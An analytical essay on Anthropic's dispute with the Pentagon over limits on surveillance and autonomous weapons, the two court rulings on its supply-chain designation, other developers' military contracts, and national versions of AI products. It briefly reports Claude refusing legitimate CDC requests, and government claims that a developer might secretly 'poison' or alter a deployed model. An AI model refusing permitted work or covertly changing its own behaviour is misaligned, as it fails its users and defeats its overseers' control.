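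Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and kept the two. Lin did not list the abandoned restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had ever considered them matters of principle. That makes it hard to say whether a rule guided the whole negotiation or only its last stage. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from these "two narrow exceptions".

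Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On autonomous weapons, he gave the same reason as in his public statement, that the models were not yet reliable enough.

He gave two arguments about surveillance. The first was again about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The second was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The second argument applies to the Pentagon's standard itself, since "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. For example, if the law lets an agency read anything people post in public, an analyst could read a few hundred posts a day, but a model could read all of them and build a file on every citizen without any single step being illegal.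 Better models would remove the worry about reliability, but the gap in the law would remain until Congress changed it.

Anthropic also gave two reasons for its position that are in tension. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. But the company also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". When a supplier advises that a tool is unfit for a job, the customer may accept the risk, whereas a supplier acting on its founding purpose will refuse whatever the customer concludes. Michael could answer the technical warning by offering more testing or human supervision, but his only answer to the other reason was to find another supplier.

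Both limits were in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start, so Anthropic had at least stated them before the Pentagon demanded a change to the terms.

### The case against a supplier's veto

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Michael made the same objection in a memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by restricting military operations beyond what the law requires.

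The argument has force. Voters elect Congress and the president, who decide what the armed forces may do. A supplier that adds its own limits takes a share of that decision, and voters cannot remove its executives. Few people would think it sensible for an aircraft manufacturer to reserve the right to say which countries its bombers could fly over, even if its judgement were good.

But a contract term binds only a customer who signs it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have done anything lawful with another company's model, so Anthropic was refusing to take part in two activities and had no power to stop them. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers supports this reply. The reply is weaker if no rival product is as good, or if replacing Claude would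 take months during a conflict. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Anthropic was the first developer of the most advanced models to put them on classified government networks, which suggests that replacing Claude would at least have been inconvenient.

Michael also relied on two incidents. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. He also said that, in a comment to a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

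The second incident matters little because Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company did not object to it.

The phone call matters more. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", but approving exceptions by telephone would do that. A prohibition with exceptions on request is more lenient than a fixed one, but it is harder to plan around, because a general has to wait for a company executive to decide. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic's attempt to be flexible gave the Pentagon its best evidence of a veto. Michael gave this account in a declaration written for the lawsuit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

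### The ultimatum

Hegseth ended the February meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential. Lin later made the same point. The threats can just about be reconciled, since the only maker of a vital part can be both indispensable and unreliable, and a government might reasonably want either to take control of the supply or to stop depending on it. But it would be strange to force a company to keep supplying software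 that you believed it might sabotage, and the Pentagon later claimed to believe this. Hegseth never invoked the act, so it remains an open question whether it could make a company retrain a model.

In the same statement, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said that Anthropic would continue to supply the Pentagon for up to six months. When Anthropic responded that day, it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House.

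Negotiations continued despite the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

By then several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had begun removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full penalties would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had already offered to give up the Pentagon contract, but the threat of losing its other customers might have changed its mind.

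### What the limits could stop

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. The government produced no evidence for this. Anthropic described in sworn statements how the models work once they are on Pentagon systems, and the government did not dispute it:

- Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down an installed model, and cannot see what users ask it.
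- The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before the Pentagon approves it.

The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were therefore promises by the customer. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the usage policy would not have stopped the software from working, and Anthropic would probably not have known. Apple's encryption, by contrast, keeps the police out whether or not they agree with Apple.

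Both sides had reasons to fight hard over contract language that could not itself stop anyone. Keeping it meant that a lawful operation could put the Pentagon in breach of contract, while deleting it meant that Anthropic would be agreeing in advance to uses it had said were wrong or unsafe. A government's promise also has some value even when the other party cannot enforce it by technical means, because the government has to answer to courts and Congress.

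Because Claude is trained to avoid harm, it may refuse a task that a contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nobody claimed that the company had caused it on purpose. Still, the model had failed legitimate government users without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should.

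The government's case moved in this direction during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training it to behave in ways the Pentagon did not want.

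### Two designations under two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) explained that one designation, which it challenged before Lin in California, rested on a section of the defence procurement code. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

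| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful (Lin) | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one (Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting) |
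| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Neither statute supports everything Hegseth announced on X. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so contractors could still use it for other work. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic, but he never withdrew the ban.

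### Lin: an open refusal is not sabotage

Lin decided that Anthropic could not be a supply-chain risk under the procurement code because it had acted openly. Congress passed the provision in 2010 out of concern about suppliers who slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. She wrote that the text addresses "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On her reading, declaring a limit is close to the opposite of sabotage, which depends on concealment.

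The government replied that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely. Lin could not see how a frank refusal and one employee's question had led the government to fear poisoned models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that were enough, Lin reasoned, the Pentagon could label any stubborn supplier an adversary.

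A defender of the Pentagon can answer that a company's openness about a contract proves nothing about how it trains its models. A company that thinks a use is gravely wrong has a motive to make its model resist that use, and tests cannot cover every situation in which a hidden refusal might appear, so its published principles are a reason for suspicion. But this answer penalises a firm for stating convictions that another firm could hold silently without penalty, even though the Pentagon can inspect the silent firm's models no better. It also requires evidence that Anthropic would deceive a customer, and the government had not reported to the court any malicious changes found in its own search of its Anthropic software.

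Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. She cited Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael, who had written that the risk grew as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk. At the hearing Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

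The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company from the penalty. If she was right, the ultimatum offered Anthropic less than it seemed to.

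The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, which ordinary contract rules had always allowed. She ruled against the much wider penalty, and against imposing it without first giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond.

### Katsas: what a supplier does, not why

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the beginning. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and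 Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. They applied a broader statute, and the case depended on its last verb, "manipulate", which they read to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The National Law Review explains that they concluded Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. They did not require a bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also made no difference that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, because the restrictions would already be built in, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

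The majority gave Anthropic no credit for openness. The practical argument for this is that if Claude refuses to help a commander with a lawful mission, the commander is no better off just because Anthropic published its principles beforehand.

One difficulty is that the reading could cover any supplier, since every supplier decides how its product works. A lorry manufacturer that fits a speed limiter has controlled how the vehicle operates, and a commander might one day need to drive faster. Katsas and Rao could answer that the secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would do. But these conditions restrain a secretary only if courts enforce them. The majority accepted that nothing less intrusive was available, even though Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. Lin, by contrast, thought the ordinary contract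 rules would have been enough, including for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

The majority's reasoning also fits the dispute badly. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete two terms from a contract, which would not have changed the model. If the danger lay in Claude's training, signing would not have reduced it. The refusal could still matter as evidence of how Anthropic would train future models. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the majority relied on both the built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, which suggests that it treated the refusal as evidence of this kind. If so, the judges were predicting what Anthropic would do, and its motives would seem relevant to that prediction.

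### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the statute. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk for which the statute lets the government blacklist a supplier. The Clearinghouse's summary of the case says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition, but this contradicts her own words and appears to be an error.

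Her view is close to Lin's, but she reached it under the broader statute, where "any person" can be the source of the risk. The Pentagon might reply that a seller's honesty protects customers from deception but not from product failure, since a car whose brakes sometimes lock is dangerous even if the mechanic admits it. But a customer who has been warned can choose not to buy, and the government always had that option. Special powers to exclude a supplier make most sense against sellers who give no warning.

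### Where the wording of the laws explains less

Mondaq observes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it, since she was interpreting a narrower definition. That is true on the question of what counts as a risk, but it does not explain why the two courts also disagreed about retaliation and procedure.

On retaliation, the majority held that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, which supports this view. Lin thought it telling that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that statement was also Anthropic's answer to the ultimatum, so the timing doesn't show whether the penalties were for the speech or the refusal.

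The breadth of the penalty is better evidence for Lin's view. If officials only wanted to protect military operations from an unreliable model, they had no reason to order agencies with no military role to stop using it, or to threaten contractors over unrelated business. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 act, which was narrower than what Trump and Hegseth had announced. The announcements may have been retaliation, and the refusal alone may have been enough to lead to the narrower designation, although the same officials made both within a week.

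The courts also drew different conclusions from the Pentagon's failure to hear from Anthropic before deciding. The Vanguard USA quotes the majority as finding that a hearing "would not have affected" the decision, so the omission was harmless. Lin considered similar omissions under the other statute and thought they might have mattered a great deal. The Pentagon's risk assessment rested largely on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, which Anthropic could have corrected in a single meeting. Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's regulations assign the task to the under secretary for intelligence.

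The majority may be right that Hegseth had made up his mind, but that is a strange reason to excuse him from listening. By that reasoning, an official would have less duty to hear from a company the more determined he was to penalise it.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company said the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's precedents on fair procedure and ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

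A week later, former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported their claims that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching.

In its response, filed on 18 November, the government told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. This claim is hard to accept if the majority's definition applies to any supplier that builds a restriction into its software, but it would be easier to accept if later courts confined the ruling to AI models, whose refusals are unusually hard to predict.

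The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its own panels.

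The government's appeal of the preliminary injunction Lin issued in March is also pending. Both sides asked the appeals court in California to pause it until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude or sign a contract containing the two limits.

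## Other AI developers: military contracts and national versions

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon announced its penalty against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for classified Pentagon work. Google followed in April. Both firms accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused, although OpenAI said its contract protected the limits Anthropic was defending. Developers also changed civilian products for governments. Apple built a version of its AI features for China, OpenAI published rules for national versions of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after several countries threatened to suspend it.

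### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three red lines and includes an extract from the contract. The extract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and each limit it sets is narrower than the red line that limit is meant to enforce.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract forbids |
|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
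| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | At first, "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |

The clauses on weapons and automated decisions forbid only what other rules already forbid. The Pentagon writes some of those rules itself, so it could relax its policy on human control and then use the model in ways the policy had ruled out. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The extract supports this only in part, because the only document it dates is a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for the testing that such weapons must pass before deployment. Other clauses may specify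 which versions of the other rules apply, but OpenAI published only the language it considered relevant.

Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added a sentence to the surveillance clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They specified that the ban covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

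The mention of purchased data addresses the gap in the law that Dario Amodei had pointed to. If an agency may lawfully buy location records from a data broker but may not use OpenAI's model to track Americans with them, the contract forbids something the law allows. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for Americans' data collected incidentally in an operation aimed at foreigners. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to what is already illegal. That reading seems strained, because the mention of purchased data would then serve little purpose.

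A contract that allows any lawful use and then restates the law does little to limit the customer. The restatement can give the supplier grounds to cancel if the government breaks the law, as OpenAI said it could, and it can protect against later changes in the law if it fixes the law as of a certain date. But it can't forbid anything that is legal when the parties sign, and a red line is supposed to hold whatever the law allows. By that standard, OpenAI's contract has one real limit, on surveillance, and two clauses that mostly repeat what the Pentagon already had to do.

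The Pentagon accepted the surveillance limit three days after penalising Anthropic for insisting on a similar one. It was apparently willing to accept a supplier's limit when the supplier presented it as one that the law already imposed and the department already supported.

### Who controls the filters

OpenAI relies more on its software than on the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters and other safeguards that it calls a "safety stack". OpenAI runs and updates this stack itself and says it keeps "full discretion" over it. It also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI said it would not supply models with the safeguards off.

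The company claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for the software, since Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard could not block anything. But Anthropic's written terms were stricter, because its usage policy prohibited the two uses even where the law allowed them.

It is unclear what would happen if one of OpenAI's filters blocked a task that the law permits. A commander could cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI could cite its discretion, and the published extract does not rank one above the other.

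OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require running them on the weapon itself. This argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for a model in a data centre that picks targets from surveillance footage and sends the list to weapons in the field. The Jerusalem Post noted that weapons targeting is among the work done on classified networks. If a model were used this way, protection would depend mostly on the human-control clause.

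The arrangement also fits awkwardly with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, though it had no technical means of doing so. OpenAI runs its own filters and could make them stricter overnight, so it has more power to interfere than Anthropic had. The Pentagon might reply that it trusts a supplier that signed its terms. If so, it was worried much more about the supplier's attitude than about the technology.

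### Google's reported terms

Google amended a Pentagon contract on 27 April to make its Gemini models available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

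The lawful-use term is better supported than the duty to adjust filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the term, but credits the claim about the duty to The Information. Other outlets repeated The Information's report, which The Jerusalem Post traced to one person familiar with the matter. The report is credible, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

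Its meaning depends on wording that has not been published. An army planner who asks how much explosive it takes to clear a road could trip a filter built for the public, and few people would object if Google loosened that filter. If the government can also ask Google to switch a filter off, the Pentagon decides what the model will refuse, at least where refusals depend on filters.

In the reported contract clause, which CGTN (2026) quoted, both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amended clause. It is also unclear whether the phrase about oversight applies only to weapons or would also allow supervised mass surveillance. The agreement reportedly adds that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.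 As reported, the clause records what both sides expect but gives Google little to enforce.

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal on the day Google amended its contract. A firm can consistently refuse to build a weapon while selling a general-purpose model to an army that builds weapons, much as a steel company might sell steel to an army but decline to make shells. That distinction would be harder to maintain if Google had to alter its filters for a particular military use, because it would then be helping to adapt the model to that use.

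xAI also supplies models for classified use, and Tom's Hardware described its terms as similarly broad. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. With several suppliers, the Pentagon loses less when one of them refuses.

### What China requires of an answer

The Pentagon wanted models that would refuse less, while China regulates both what a model must refuse and what it must answer. The main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They impose a duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they prohibit content that threatens national unity or harms "the nation's image". The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

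A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an official filing. The state can use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which would probably mean blocking them.

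A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 turns these duties into tests. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to breaching trade secrets. Its main tests work as follows:

- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- The provider builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.
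- It builds another bank of at least 500 that the model should *not* refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".
- It keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.

The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer could not pass by filtering a model that often gives forbidden answers. The developer would have to train the model to give acceptable answers.

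The rule against refusing certain questions goes further than the censorship Google accepted in 2006. Google could leave out a page and tell the user that something was missing. A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail the standard, so it has to answer some, and its answers must not harm the national image or undermine social stability. The provider ends up presenting the state's preferred account as its own product's answer.

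It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these requirements. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese firms were competing and how often they updated their models.

### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple could not launch Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in China until the internet regulator registered it. The regulator did so in July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* cites Reuters for the claim that Apple was the first foreign firm approved to offer its own model there.

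Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report* relayed an early Bloomberg story, from February 2025, that described Apple's Chinese partner, Alibaba, as "the censorship layer" on top of Apple's models. According to the story, the Chinese government would ask Alibaba for any changes it wanted.

By August 2026 Reuters was reporting that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's support. The two companies announced the final arrangement on 31 October. According to Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026), Apple's own models run the main features, such as summaries and rewriting. Users can also connect Alibaba's model, Qwen, which answers general questions through Siri and generates text and images. Apple asks for permission before it sends Qwen a question, document or photo. In early December the public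 release was still due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

The permission step protects privacy but gives no choice about censorship, because a user who never connects Qwen still relies on an Apple model that the Chinese regulator had to approve. In Global Times' account, the companies talked about consent, devices and languages but not content rules, so it is hard to say how much of the filtering Apple does itself and how much it leaves to Alibaba. Alibaba knows the rules well, since its cloud division helped draft the national standard.

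For models that run on a phone, the standard requires the phone to check generated text against a keyword library, log those checks, and be able to upload or export the logs. Apple has long defended its phones by saying that it builds no new means of access. If it followed the standard, it built software that checks what a phone's owner generates and logs the checks, which is a new capability in the sense used here. That software would not necessarily be a backdoor, and the standard does not say that the logs must go to the police. But it would be a bigger concession than removing apps from a store, because Apple would have written the software and put it on the phone.

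Apple had an alternative, which was to go on selling iPhones in China without the features, as it had until then.

### OpenAI's rules for national versions

OpenAI offers governments customised versions of ChatGPT through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it runs "in coordination with the US government". The company is testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* described a reported project with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, to adapt ChatGPT to the Emirates' dialect, culture and laws by further training an existing model.

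In February 2026 the company set out the limits in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). A national version of ChatGPT may:

- use the local language, accent and tone, and reflect local culture and teaching;
- leave out content that local law prohibits, if each affected answer tells the user what type of information is missing and why;
- include added information, if it is marked as added.

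It may not:

- enable severe harms, among them persecution, mass surveillance and terrorism;
- help to exclude or manipulate people, or to weaken their part in civic life;
- change "the substance or balance of facts presented";
- cut people off from trustworthy information that matters for their safety.

OpenAI's rule, like Apple's statements about backdoors, is a prohibition stated before any public dispute. It is weakest where a legally required omission changes the balance of facts. Suppose a country bans criticism of its king, and a user asks whether the king has ruled well. ChatGPT could list his achievements and add that the law requires it to leave out criticism. Every fact listed would be true and the user would know that something was missing, but the balance would have shifted in the king's favor.

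OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, says that localisation must not override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February post repeated the promise without the exception, but it allows for omissions required by law, which suggests that OpenAI still needs one.

OpenAI's promises about balance and disclosure cover only products it offers directly to consumers, while its limits on severe harm, manipulation and privacy violations cover every use of its models. A ministry that built its own chatbot on OpenAI's technology would therefore have to respect those limits, but OpenAI has not promised that the ministry's users would learn what had been left out.

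OpenAI's rules seem to rule out a Chinese version of ChatGPT. China's standard calls for approved answers on political subjects, which would often change the substance of the facts. OpenAI could more easily accommodate a smaller country with a short list of banned topics, and it could treat the two countries differently without breaking its rules.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government also makes demands about what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and that show "ideological neutrality". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideology it is meant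 to exclude. Treating one side's ideas as bias fits oddly with the order's call for neutrality.

Agencies apply it through the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Every supplier has to provide its usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask what the model's filters block and whether the supplier has changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

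Any change a supplier made to keep such a contract would be a compelled modification, but the memorandum requires little. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see that they are there. That exception resembles OpenAI's rule for legal omissions, since in both cases disclosure makes an otherwise forbidden change acceptable.

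Large developers already publish most of the basic documents, so many could probably respond with paperwork. Merve Hickok, writing in Lawfare in March 2026, criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has since made the memorandum mandatory purchasing policy, including for the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Suppliers send agencies the more detailed disclosures but need not publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any firm changed its model's answers because of the order.

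A developer would need separate versions to meet both the American and the Chinese rules, unless it sold to only one of the two governments. The American rules apply only to models the federal government buys, so a firm that objects to them can give up that customer and keep the rest of the American market. A firm that rejects China's rules can't offer its model to the Chinese public.

### Grok and the demand for more filters

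In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to produce pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear. These included private individuals, and DW reported that some of the images showed children. Governments wanted xAI to *add* a filter, which would mostly protect people who weren't using Grok.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes how X gave way in stages. X first limited image editing to paying users, so fewer people could make sexualized images of real people, but those users still could. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* reports a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of global revenue. California's attorney general was also investigating, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok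 from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

On 14 January X announced a worldwide block on the Grok account editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating new images of this kind, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which created national versions of the product.

Musk had called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". If he saw the filters that way, it is surprising that X applied the editing block even in countries where no law required it. If X was trying to protect the people in the pictures, it makes little sense to limit image generation by the user's location, because someone in a country without such a law could still ask for a picture of a British politician in underwear. There may be a practical reason for the difference. Editing can start from a photograph of anyone, while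 a model given only a name can draw a good likeness only of someone well known. X did not give this or any other reason in its published statement.

Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites reports that, despite the new limits, users in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. The limits reportedly covered public requests to the Grok account but not the separate Grok assistant inside X. Ofcom welcomed the announcement of the limits that day and kept its investigation open.

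## Whether the encryption arguments apply to AI models

X restricted some of Grok's image generation only in countries where the images were illegal. Apple told the court in 2016 that it could not confine a weakness in that way, because software written to open one iPhone could be made to open others. Defenders of encryption have relied on that argument, and have also argued that the firm cannot do what the government asks and that other governments will demand the same. An AI developer could make all three arguments, but their strength depends on what the government wants it to change.

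### Four demands on a developer

A government that wants fewer limits on a model can ask its developer for any of four things.

| Demand | What the developer does | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the contract terms | Deletes a ban on some use and leaves the software alone | Yes, when the contract ends or comes up for renewal |
| Switch off a safety filter | Stops blocking one customer's requests or answers | Yes, as long as it runs the filter |
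| Retrain the model | Produces new weights that refuse less | Yes, as long as it runs the model |
| Hand over the weights | Gives the customer a copy to run and alter | No |

Handing over the weights effectively meets the other three demands, because a customer with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, train it to refuse less, and ignore the contract with little risk that the developer will notice.

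A developer gives up some control over a model by installing it on a customer's systems. Anthropic cannot reach or shut down the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, so it can no longer withdraw them. But officials cannot retrain a model through a platform that only lets them send it questions.

### A weakness for one customer

The argument that a weakness built for one party exists for everyone does not apply to a change in contract terms, because changing the terms doesn't require building anything. If Anthropic had dropped its two bans for the Pentagon, a hospital using the commercial Claude would still have had the same model, filters and usage policy.

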